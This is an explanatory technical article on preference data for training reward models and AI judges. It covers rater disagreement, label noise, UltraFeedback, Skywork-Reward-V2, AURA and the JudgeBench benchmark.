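| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals in different styles | 0% | 20% |

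One MultiPref prompt asks for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". A majority vote can show which poem more raters prefer, but neither poem is the correct answer. A developer who trains on the majority's choices gets a model that serves the majority, and filtering out the other votes removes the evidence that some raters wanted something else.

The causes in the table are the researchers' inferences, since they didn't ask the raters. Raters can disagree about a long and a short answer because of their length, but also because one rater overlooked a mistake in the long one. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. What a label should record is also disputed. Under guidelines like NVIDIA's, which penalise unnecessary length, a rater who rewards it has broken a rule while honestly reporting a preference. That is an error if the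 label should record what the guidelines favour, but not if it should record what people like.

Ordinary reward models' scores don't reveal these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained one such model to predict the combined HelpSteer2 grades. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when the raters agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when most raters saw a tie. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the difference was 1.34, closer to the agreed pairs than to the ties. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem. The size of the ordinary models' score differences was slightly worse than guessing at distinguishing divided pairs from agreed ones.

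The researchers' alternative predicts a mean score μ and a spread σ for each answer. The difference between one rater's scores for answers A and B then follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big),$$

where ρ allows for raters who judge similar answers alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. Take two answers with equal means. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model expects 68 percent of raters to see a tie and almost none to have a strong preference. If it is 2, the model expects 20 percent to see a tie and 45 percent to have a strong preference, half of them for each answer. The Bradley-Terry formula can't make this distinction.

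This model matched a Bradley-Terry model at picking the preferred answer, with 68 percent accuracy on HelpSteer2. Given one pair that raters disagreed on and one they agreed on, it identified the disputed pair 58 percent of the time on HelpSteer2 and 62 percent on MultiPref, modestly better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

AI judges are as decisive as ordinary reward models, even when raters disagree. One judge named a winner in 65 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs that strongly divided the raters, the same share as for pairs on which they agreed. When MultiPref raters were split between an answer that complied with a request and a refusal, the judge preferred compliance in 68 percent of cases and refusal in 18 percent. A developer whose model refuses by policy therefore loses points on questions that divide people. Zhang and colleagues also used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive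 prompts in WildBench, an AI-judged benchmark. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge favoured compliance every time. They recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Outvoting a rater and respecting a rater's taste both assume that the rater has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use sixty years of survey research to argue that raters often don't have one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the respondent has no opinion but answers anyway. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind. Raters may also misread the task or understand a word like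 "helpful" differently, and someone who always takes it to mean "informative" will still look consistent.

Surveys get quite different results when they offer a "don't know" option, but HelpSteer raters can't report a tie and have to choose even when they see no difference. If five raters choose randomly between −1 and 1, at least three will match, and NVIDIA's rule will record a slight preference with no disagreement. The instruction to pick the shorter of two equal answers should make such choices less random, but they still don't show that a rater thought one answer was better. Forcing a choice also reveals some real preferences. In 45.5 percent of the pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness score, the comparison still produced a winner, although random choices would account for some of these.

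To detect missing preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score how harmful a prompt is. Both scales run to 100. With an embedding model, they matched similar prompts that the same person had rated, using a similarity threshold of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called a match inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

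By this measure, 136 of 683 matches in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own matches. For the overall share to be so much lower, a minority of raters must have contributed many consistent matches.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical both times. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed preferences, a rater scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. For PluriHarms, the researchers examined three pairs of prompts that they judged to have the same meaning. In 17 percent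 of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

In PluriHarms, these inconsistencies did not average out the way random errors around a common view would. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of the prompts.

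The researchers argue against inattention as the explanation, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be. Two other doubts are harder to dismiss. A rater who scores almost everything between 90 and 100 can't be 15 points inconsistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6 percent.

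The figure also isn't a flip rate for preference pairs, because the raters in PluriHarms scored one prompt at a time, which is harder to do consistently than choosing between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

In HelpSteer, a set of ratings like −1, −1 and 1 could come from a slip, a difference in taste or a random guess, and we can't tell which from the data because each rater saw the pair only once. Showing a small share of the pairs to the same raters again would help separate these causes. A rater with a settled taste would mostly repeat the choice, one who had slipped would usually correct it, and one without an opinion would change it about half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small repeated subsets as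 an affordable check.

### Whether to drop close pairs

Since raters disagree most about answers of similar quality, a developer might simply leave those pairs out. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for this. Suppose that a share p of all raters would choose the answer labelled as better. Training on a single label treats p as if it were 1. If Δ is the difference between the reward model's scores, the loss on that pair is off by (1 − p)Δ, and the paper gives the average squared error as

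$$\text{MSE} = \big[\operatorname{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p]-1)^2\big]\cdot \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The first factor is small when nearly all raters would agree on nearly every pair. But selecting pairs with large score differences also increases the second factor. Both factors depend on Δ, but the formula treats them as unrelated, so the experiments are better evidence than the derivation.

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the size of the score difference, and trained new reward models on subsets containing the top 40 to 90 percent. They ignored the sign of the difference, so they kept pairs where the model's scores strongly contradicted the label. To check the ranking, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworker on 83 percent of pairs in the fifth with the largest score differences and on less than half in the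 fifth with the smallest.

The researchers then trained policies with these reward models and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. The win rate of Llama-2-7B rose from 80 percent with all the pairs to 90 percent with the top 60 percent of them. Mistral-7B rose from 64 to 75 percent with the top half, and a smaller model from 65 to 70 percent with the top 40 percent. Random subsets of the same size gave much smaller gains or none. These are the best results from several cut-offs, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit, and for the two larger models, keeping even fewer pairs lowered the win rate again. The reward models became more confident, but their accuracy on test pairs barely changed.

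*From Individual to Common* (Yin and Shi, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Its Donkey dataset has 10,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, each with two answers from GPT-4o. On a ten-point scale, the answers have an average quality of 9.33 and differ by 1.20, compared with 8.64 and 5.51 for similar prompts from UltraFeedback, an older dataset labeled by a language model. Yin and Shi label the Donkey pairs with reward models, then train a small policy directly on the pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. For each version of the labels, the table shows the average result on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Training on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs gave 41.0.

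| Labels on the Donkey pairs | Pairs | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 42.6 |
| Random | 10,000 | 46.4 |
| Reward model 1 (Skywork-Reward) | 10,000 | 56.4 |
| Reward model 2 (ArmoRM) | 10,000 | 54.7 |
| Only pairs on which both agree | about 6,000 | 55.9 |
| The same pairs with labels reversed | about 6,000 | 36.6 |
| Agreed pairs, plus random labels on the rest | 10,000 | 54.6 |

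The two reward models agree on 63 percent of the pairs, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance, but those pairs account for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the disputed pairs raises the score by half a point with the first model's labels and lowers it by about a point with the second's. Training on all pairs with random labels still raises the score by almost four points, so part of the benefit must come from exposure to GPT-4o's writing. Requiring four judges to agree left only 3,000 pairs, and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 52.2 to 46.7.

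The better chat scores depended more on having at least one good answer in each pair than on the small difference in quality. When Yin and Shi paired GPT-4o's answers with answers from a much weaker model, the AlpacaEval 2 score was practically the same, at 52.4. When both answers came from the weak model, the score dropped to 43.3 despite a large difference in quality. Close pairs of good answers did preserve the policy's other abilities. A policy trained on them solved 21.4 percent of the math test problems, compared with 16.8 percent when GPT-4o's answers were paired with the weak model's.

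The two studies differ in who labelled the pairs, how good the answers were and what the researchers trained. The training method probably matters least, since Lin and colleagues also improved a DPO policy by dropping close pairs, raising its win rate from 67 to 74 percent. The labels are a more likely explanation for the different results. In HH-RLHF, a close pair has one crowdworker's choice, which another person might reverse. A reward model applies the same criteria to all 10,000 Donkey pairs, so a model can learn something consistent from its labels even when the differences are subtle. Both results support dropping pairs whose labels a second labeller wouldn't reproduce, which isn't the same as dropping pairs whose answers are close. However, two reward models can agree because they share a bias, and the AI judge that scored the chat benchmarks may share it too.

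Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA keep a slight preference if the raters agree on it, but give it less weight. They multiply the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, so a pair with a much better answer counts three times as much as one with a slightly better answer. A soft label would instead treat the slight preference as only probably right. Weighting the loss raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7 without removing any more pairs. They also expect it to limit the damage from wrong labels, since raters are more likely to pick the wrong answer when the difference is slight.

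## UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward-V2: pairs labelled by language models

Paying several raters for every pair is expensive, and NVIDIA's third HelpSteer collection has only about 40,000 pairs. A language model can label hundreds of thousands of pairs by one written standard for much less money. GPT-4 supplied all the labels in UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset that developers of open chatbots still use widely. Skywork-Reward-V2, from July 2025, starts from 40 million existing pairs, many labelled by models, and uses a small set of human-checked pairs to decide which labels to keep.

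### From four ratings to one pair

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. GPT-4 read the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following a written standard for each grade and giving a reason for each rating. In a separate pass, it critiqued each answer on its own and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

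One prompt asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to Falcon-40B's 46-word answer, which suggests the morning or afternoon. GPT-4 gave a 4 to its own answer, which recommends taking them with a meal containing fat, and commented that the answer could have been more detailed. It gave a 5 to Llama-2-70B-Chat's long list of tips and another 5 to UltraLM-13B's answer, which recommends the morning or early afternoon for the doubtful reason that the body makes more vitamin D in sunlight then. The ratings rise with length here, though longer answers can also be more complete.

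To get pairs, Cui and colleagues average the four ratings into one score per answer,

$$s(y) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(a_{\text{instruction}} + a_{\text{truth}} + a_{\text{honesty}} + a_{\text{help}}\big),$$

and prefer the answer with the higher score. On instruction-following alone, the vitamin D prompt gives five pairs out of a possible six, because the top two answers tie. The other ratings can change the order. Suppose GPT-4's answer got 5, 5 and 4 on the remaining aspects and UltraLM's got 3, 4 and 4. The averages would be 4.5 and 4.0, and GPT-4's answer would become the chosen one. Four answers per prompt allow 383,802 pairs in all, and Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because they left out ties.

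Many developers who use DPO train on a simpler version of UltraFeedback, which Tunstall and colleagues made for the chatbot Zephyr. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), this version keeps one pair per prompt. The chosen answer is the one with the highest overall mark, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. If the overall marks for the vitamin D answers followed the ratings above, the pair would have a one in three chance of being the two top answers, and one would be labelled better even though GPT-4 had rated them equal.

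### Where the conversion goes wrong

The simpler version relies on a single mark per answer, and some of those marks were wrong. Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the pairs by mark and found chosen answers with a 10 but a highly negative critique. They narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, or 3 percent of the prompts if each example comes from a different prompt. Picking the highest of four marks makes such errors more harmful, because an answer with a mistaken 10 almost always becomes the chosen one. An answer with a mistaken 1 usually drops out of the dataset, since only one of the three losers is kept. Argilla rebuilt its pairs from the four aspect ratings instead of the single mark.

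Cui and colleagues compared the two kinds of score by training one reward model on UltraFeedback's averaged ratings and another on its overall marks, both mixed with three human-labelled datasets. Across four sets of human comparisons, the model trained on averaged ratings picked the preferred answer 71.0 percent of the time, against 69.9 percent for the other. About three-quarters of the difference came from OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons (65.2 against 62.0 percent), which neither model had trained on. One explanation they offer is that GPT-4 scores answers more consistently when it reads four side by side than when it marks them one by one.

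Their reward model also uses the size of the rating gap. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big),$$

where the margin m lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the gap. When the two scores are equal, a margin of 1 raises the slope of the loss from 0.50 to 0.73. An answer that GPT-4 badly overrates therefore pushes the scores harder than one it overrates slightly.

A single verdict also hides conflicts between values. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, rescored 500 random pairs from the one-pair-per-prompt version. Two general reward models agreed with the label on 73.0 and 74.6 percent of them, but a scorer trained to rate safety agreed on only 45.2 percent. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The evidence for a conflict is weak, since 45.2 percent is only 24 pairs short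 of an even split. But the result does show that the label is nearly useless as a guide to safety, which isn't surprising because none of GPT-4's four ratings covers safety.

Even with good ratings, which two answers are paired matters a lot. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several pairing rules on the UltraFeedback prompts by training a policy on each set of pairs. UltraFeedback's own rule raised the average over four benchmarks by 3.6 points, random pairing by 4.6, and pairing the best answer with the worst by 11.1. Most of the extra gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which is scored by an AI judge. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the policy trained on best-and-worst pairs got 1.6 points worse.

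### An estimate of 6 percent

In May 2026, Pan and colleagues estimated UltraFeedback's noise at 6.09 percent, using the same Cleanlab tool that flagged 39 percent of HH-RLHF. They took 97,816 individual answers with GPT-4's overall mark and labelled those above the median good and the rest bad. Cleanlab's classifier flagged 5,957 of these answers.

This figure isn't a flip rate, because the method never compares two answers to the same prompt. If GPT-4 gave the worse of two answers a 9 and the better one an 8, both could be above the median, and the method would miss the error. It could also flag an answer just above the median even though every pair containing that answer is labelled correctly.

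The classifier also learns from the labels it is checking. If GPT-4 always added a point for length, the classifier would learn the same bias and not flag the resulting errors. A low figure can therefore mean that the labeller is consistent, whether or not its labels are right. This may partly explain why UltraFeedback looks so much cleaner than HH-RLHF, which many crowdworkers labelled.

Other ways of checking give much higher figures.

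| Reference | Sample | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab's classifier | 97,816 single answers | 6% |
| Two general reward models | 500 pairs | 25% and 27% |
| Majority of three people | 400 pairs | 31% |
| Safety scorer | 500 pairs | 55% |

The third row comes from Cui and colleagues, who asked students to compare answers and allowed ties. Only a quarter of those pairs came from UltraFeedback, so the figure is more about GPT-4 as a judge than about the dataset. The students agreed with one another on 55 to 58 percent of the pairs and with GPT-4 on about 60 percent, so ambiguity must account for much of the 31 percent. On reasoning questions, however, the students' majority came close to an expert's verdicts on which answers were correct, and GPT-4 declared fewer ties and more losses for the model under test than the students did.

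### Errors that a model repeats

When a single model labels every pair, its habits affect all the labels, whereas some of the differing habits of many raters cancel out. Cui and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by drawing answers from models of different sizes within the same family, so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. This makes style a less reliable clue to quality, but GPT-4 can still prefer one style over another when it labels the pairs.

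Using several models as labellers helps less than one might hope, because the models share biases. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer was made to look more attractive. With each pair shown in both orders to cancel position bias, the judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6 percent of pairs. Always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9 percent. On LLMBar's easy pairs, the median judge scored 89 percent.

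These pairs are designed to mislead judges, so the 45.6 percent figure can't be used to estimate the error rate on ordinary data. But random errors can't push accuracy below one half, and 72 percent of the judges scored below it, so they share a mistake. A majority vote among such judges would mostly repeat that mistake.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each judge's internal activations and a set of human labels. The probes picked the right answer on 84.6 percent of the same pairs. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' activations often contained information that pointed to the better answer even when their verdicts were wrong, and probes trained on human labels could recover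 some of it.

A judge can also favour models trained on data from a model related to it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found this bias in its experiments, and found it harder to detect than previously known biases. The judge and the model that generated the data may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to one family. UltraFeedback creates the conditions for this bias because GPT-4 wrote some of the answers and rated all of them, and developers often test models trained on the dataset with benchmarks that GPT-4 judges.

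It is hard to tell whether leakage inflated UltraFeedback's own results. Cui and colleagues used the dataset to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model and compared it with OpenAI models on three benchmarks. On a common set of 266 comparisons, its average win rate was 67.3 percent with GPT-4 as judge and 64.3 percent with people. The gap was much larger on one benchmark, where the model won 61.0 percent with GPT-4 and 46.3 percent with people. A preference shared by different AI judges explains this gap better than GPT-4 favouring a related model, because Claude 3 Sonnet, from a different company, gave the model a 73.5 percent win rate on the same benchmark. The opponent there was also an OpenAI model, so any bias GPT-4 has towards related models could have raised or lowered the win rate.

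### Skywork-Reward-V2: a verified core for 40 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that poor data had held back open reward models. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, and models with higher RewardBench scores often did no better on other benchmarks. The researchers gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and processed them in two stages.

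The first stage covers about a million pairs, including all those with original human labels, and runs for eight rounds. A language model writes notes on each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user would want from a good answer, and a guideline for judging the pair. Human annotators then correct the notes and decide the labels for a small part of the data, starting from an 80,000-pair set that Skywork had already published. They must look up factual claims with a search engine and have a model run any code. They may consult strong language models but must decide for themselves. The pairs they verify form the "gold" set, and the pairs that models label go into the "silver" set.

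Each round begins by training a reward model on silver pairs and testing it on gold ones. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to a gold pair's verified label. The researchers use it to decide how many similar unverified pairs to fetch:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

Each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong adds eight new pairs to be labelled. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the pair adds four, and at 0.95 it adds one. New labels therefore go mainly to the kinds of pair that the reward model handles badly.

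Several language models label the fetched pairs. The prompt for each pair includes the most similar gold pairs, with their human verdicts, as examples. Each model judges a pair several times, and the researchers combine the votes first within each model and then across models. The labelled pairs join the silver set for the next round.

The second stage processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. In one check, the best reward model from the first stage scores each pair, and the pair stays if its recorded label gets a probability above one half. Otherwise the language models judge it, again with gold pairs as examples. The other check uses a second, "gold" reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair passes if its recorded label agrees with the gold reward model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this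 second check without new labelling.

In total, 26 million of the 40 million pairs were kept. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained only on these pairs, averaged 85.8 percent over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model averaged 73.8 percent and was almost nine times as large. Some of the new model's score comes from agreeing with benchmark labels that a 2026 audit found to be wrong.

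### Curation against sheer size

Liu and colleagues tested whether more data helps, using an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data did not raise the reward model above its starting level. The model kept improving as they added curated pairs, and 290,000 of these were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Flipping the labels of the discarded pairs and adding them back helped further in every round. In the final version, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. The gain suggests that most of the discarded labels were wrong, because flipping labels that were right at least half the time should not have helped.

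The researchers repeated the first round of curation with parts left out to see which parts mattered. Filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model, and giving the model labellers similar gold pairs as examples added another 0.9.

A second experiment suggests that something other than human judgement was missing. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions.

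| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the model's notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first gain could be due to which pairs the annotators happened to get, but the last gain is too large for that. People who only read two answers and picked one, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, contributed little more than the language models. Most of the benefit came from looking things up and running code.

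These comparisons cover one of the eight rounds, because repeating all eight would have taken too long. They also depend on the language models that Liu and colleagues used as labellers, and they mention the limits of those models as a possible reason for the 0.1. Stronger models with search tools might do better without human help.

### AURA: spreading trust from a hundred checks

Skywork's core guides models that label pairs. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, June 2026) uses an even smaller core to correct verdicts that a judge has already given. It estimates the probability that a person would agree with the judge on each comparison, then keeps the verdicts that look reliable and reverses the others.

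AURA first turns each comparison into a vector. A frozen reward model encodes both answers, and AURA subtracts the loser's encoding from the winner's, so that comparisons the judge decided on similar grounds should lie close together. A small network learns from the human-verified comparisons to predict q. AURA adjusts this prediction using nearby comparisons and the distance to trusted ones, which gives an updated estimate $\tilde q$. For comparisons that remain uncertain, it spreads evidence from the trusted and distrusted ones around them:

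$$q^{+} = \tilde q + \eta_{+}\, m^{+}(1-\tilde q), \qquad q^{\text{new}} = q^{+} - \eta_{-}\, m^{-} q^{+}.$$

Here $m^{+}$ and $m^{-}$ are the amounts of evidence for and against the judge, and the two η values limit how much the estimate changes. If $\tilde q$ is 0.5, the evidence is 0.6 in favour and 0.2 against, and both η values are 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.65 and then falls to about 0.59. People then check some of the comparisons that are still unresolved, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle.

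The researchers tested AURA on comparisons from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which both include human preferences. The table shows how often the final verdicts matched the human labels on coding questions, with the number of human labels in brackets. The alternatives are four standard methods that learn from verified comparisons.

| Judge | Comparisons | Judge alone | Best alternative | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
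| GPT-5.4 | 2,949 | 63.9% | 63.2% (590) | 67.2% (101) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,884 | 53.7% | 59.2% (1,777) | 77.7% (279) |

All four alternatives made GPT-5.4's verdicts worse, despite having nearly six times as many human labels. AURA's improvement was modest but consistent across runs, which differed by at most two points.

The Qwen result is surprisingly high. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that two people agree on 64.6 percent of MT-Bench comparisons. At that rate, even a judge that always picked the answer most people prefer would match a randomly chosen rater at most 77 percent of the time. People may agree more often on coding questions or in Chatbot Arena, but a result at that limit from a corrected 7-billion-parameter judge needs to be repeated independently, especially since AURA's runs with this judge varied by almost ten points.

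In an ablation with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full method reversed 164 verdicts and raised agreement from 63.6 to 66.9 percent. Without the spreading step, it reversed 2,250 verdicts and agreement fell to 53.4 percent. Choosing the comparisons for human review at random lowered agreement by only about half a point. The spreading step therefore seems to help largely by keeping a network trained on very few labels from reversing large numbers of the judge's verdicts.

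### What the core corrects and what it passes on

A core of human-verified pairs can correct a bias that language models have but the human checkers don't. Skywork's earlier reward model, built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, picked the right answer in 49 percent of RM-Bench's hardest cases, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The new one did so in 87 percent. A Qwen model of the same size reached only 70 percent with the same 26 million pairs, so the data can't explain the whole gain, but an improvement is what one would expect from labels based on looking things up and running code.

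If the annotators have a bias, the same process spreads it. Suppose Skywork's annotators tend to prefer a confident tone when they can't settle a question by searching. The model labellers then learn the same preference from the gold labels in their worked examples. The gold labels also determine which version of the reward model counts as best, and they are the only labels the gold reward model is trained on. The consistency checks compare these models with one another, so agreement is weak evidence against a bias they all inherited. Correctly labelled pairs that favour the more hesitant answer would tend to fail the checks, and flipping the discarded pairs would make those labels wrong. A reward model trained on the result would learn to treat confidence as a mark of quality.

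The core also depends partly on language models. A model drafts the guideline for each pair before an annotator sees it, and annotators can use other models for help. Annotators can correct the errors they notice, but a model's bias that looks reasonable to them will remain in the labels.

Zhang and colleagues warn in the AURA paper that a method may preserve and amplify the original bias if it starts from a fixed division into reliable and unreliable verdicts. AURA keeps revising that division for unverified comparisons. It also did well in simulations where the comparisons chosen for human review were lopsided, with an accuracy of 84 to 85 percent compared with 74 percent for the uncorrected verdicts. Bias in the human verdicts is a more serious problem because AURA treats those verdicts as fixed. If several checkers make the same mistake about one kind of answer, AURA treats correct verdicts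 on similar comparisons as less reliable, and more checks by the same people would strengthen the error. Detecting it requires some labels that don't depend on the checkers' opinions, such as the result of running the code.

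## JudgeBench: pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

JudgeBench is a set of 350 preference pairs for testing AI judges. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer to the same hard question, and the label comes from an answer key or from running code. No rater chooses between the answers, so raters' shared tastes can't influence the labels.

### Correctness before style

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) defend this kind of label in *JudgeBench* by ranking the criteria for comparing answers. Following the instruction comes first. If both answers do that, the factually and logically correct one is better, and style decides only between answers that are both correct. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Spain. "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. "Madrid" is better than both, even if it is clumsily worded.

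Most people can tell whether an answer follows the instruction and which style they prefer, but checking a proof or a program is much harder. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers who lack the time or expertise will choose the answer that looks more plausible or is longer, so their votes reflect style on questions where correctness should decide. The argument is weaker for easier questions, since the students who compared answers for UltraFeedback's builders came close to an expert's verdicts on reasoning questions. The ranking also doesn't help when a question has no correct answer, as with the choice between a gold and a silver necklace.

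### From an exam question to a pair

Tan and colleagues start from questions whose answers can be checked. The knowledge questions are from MMLU-Pro, a collection of 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. The logic puzzles and competition mathematics are from LiveBench, and the programming problems are from LiveCodeBench, which collects them from coding contests. The same steps work for any set of questions with checkable answers, and developers also use such pairs of correct and incorrect answers to train judges.

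For the knowledge part, the researchers drew 100 questions per discipline and had GPT-4o answer each one five times. They discarded every question it got right all five times or wrong all five times, leaving 347 of the 1,400. They then took 11 pairs per discipline, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

One question in the benchmark asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel, which is the most information it can carry. The output power is 2 and the noise power is 1. The formula is

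$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right),$$

where P is the power of the signal and N that of the noise. The output is signal plus independent noise, so the signal's power is 2 − 1 = 1 and the capacity is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. One of GPT-4o's answers follows these steps. The other puts the output power into the formula as if it were the signal's, and gets ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.7925 bits. The key gives 0.5, which settles the label. Both answers use a correct formula and work through it neatly, so a rater who doesn't know the subject would have little to go on.

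GPT-4o had to end each multiple-choice answer with the letter of its chosen option written five times, and a program did the first check by searching for that string. The program sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of a typo. In a question about jaw muscles, GPT-4o reached the right option, I, but wrote "IIIIi". The researchers therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each answer with the key, and dropped any answer on which the two checks disagreed.

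The two checks agreed on 97.7 percent of the 7,000 knowledge answers. The other 2.3 percent, about 160 answers, could have done disproportionate harm, because a question that GPT-4o always gets right would enter the benchmark if the program marked just one of its five answers wrong. The resulting pair would contain two correct answers. A judge could also have learned to pick the answer with the tidier ending.

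The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. That is small, but enlarging the knowledge part to 770 pairs did not change the ranking of six judges on that part.

### Why one model writes both answers

JudgeBench takes both answers in a pair from the same model. Pairing answers from different models would have been easier, but a weak model's mistakes can be obvious, and a judge could choose by style or favour its own writing. When GPT-4o writes both answers, they look much alike. The correct ones average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 561. A superficial judge that only compares embeddings scored 47.5 percent on these pairs in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), no better than chance.

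Tan and colleagues also expected that a model that can't answer a question reliably would struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This makes the pairs difficult, especially for the model that wrote them. To measure the effect, they built another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had judged 64.3 percent of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 44.8 percent of its own.

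Claude's pairs were somewhat harder in general, which explains part of this drop of almost 20 points. Three models that had written neither set lost between 1 and 7 points. The remaining drop of at least 12 points probably comes from Claude judging its own answers. The standard set, which GPT-4o wrote, therefore probably understates GPT-4o's ability as a judge compared with other models.

### Scoring in both orders

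JudgeBench shows the judge each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues propose. The judge gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Anything else counts as an error.

A judge that guesses afresh each time scores 25 percent under this rule, since it must guess correctly twice. Tan and colleagues compare all scores with 50 percent, which is the right baseline only for a judge that guesses once and keeps the same answer when the order changes. Some of the judges they place below random guessing may therefore have had some ability to identify the correct answer, but not consistently.

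Reward models have an advantage here, because the order can't affect their scores. Skywork, for example, trained a reward model and a judge from the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The reward model scored 62.3 percent and the judge 53.4 percent. The judge changed its choice with the order on 18.9 percent of the pairs, and on each of those it was right in one of the two orders. Its average accuracy on a single showing was therefore 62.9 percent, almost the same as the reward model's.

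### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The AI judges of 2024 did badly on JudgeBench. GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent when it gave only a verdict, and 56.6 percent when the prompt told it to answer the question itself first. Judges trained for the task scored between 13 and 57 percent. The worst of them, PandaLM, had a context window of only 2,048 tokens and declared a tie in 479 of its 700 judgements.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on the same 350 pairs, again in both orders, but with a different prompt and mostly at low reasoning effort.

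| Judge | Source | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tan and colleagues | 56.6% |
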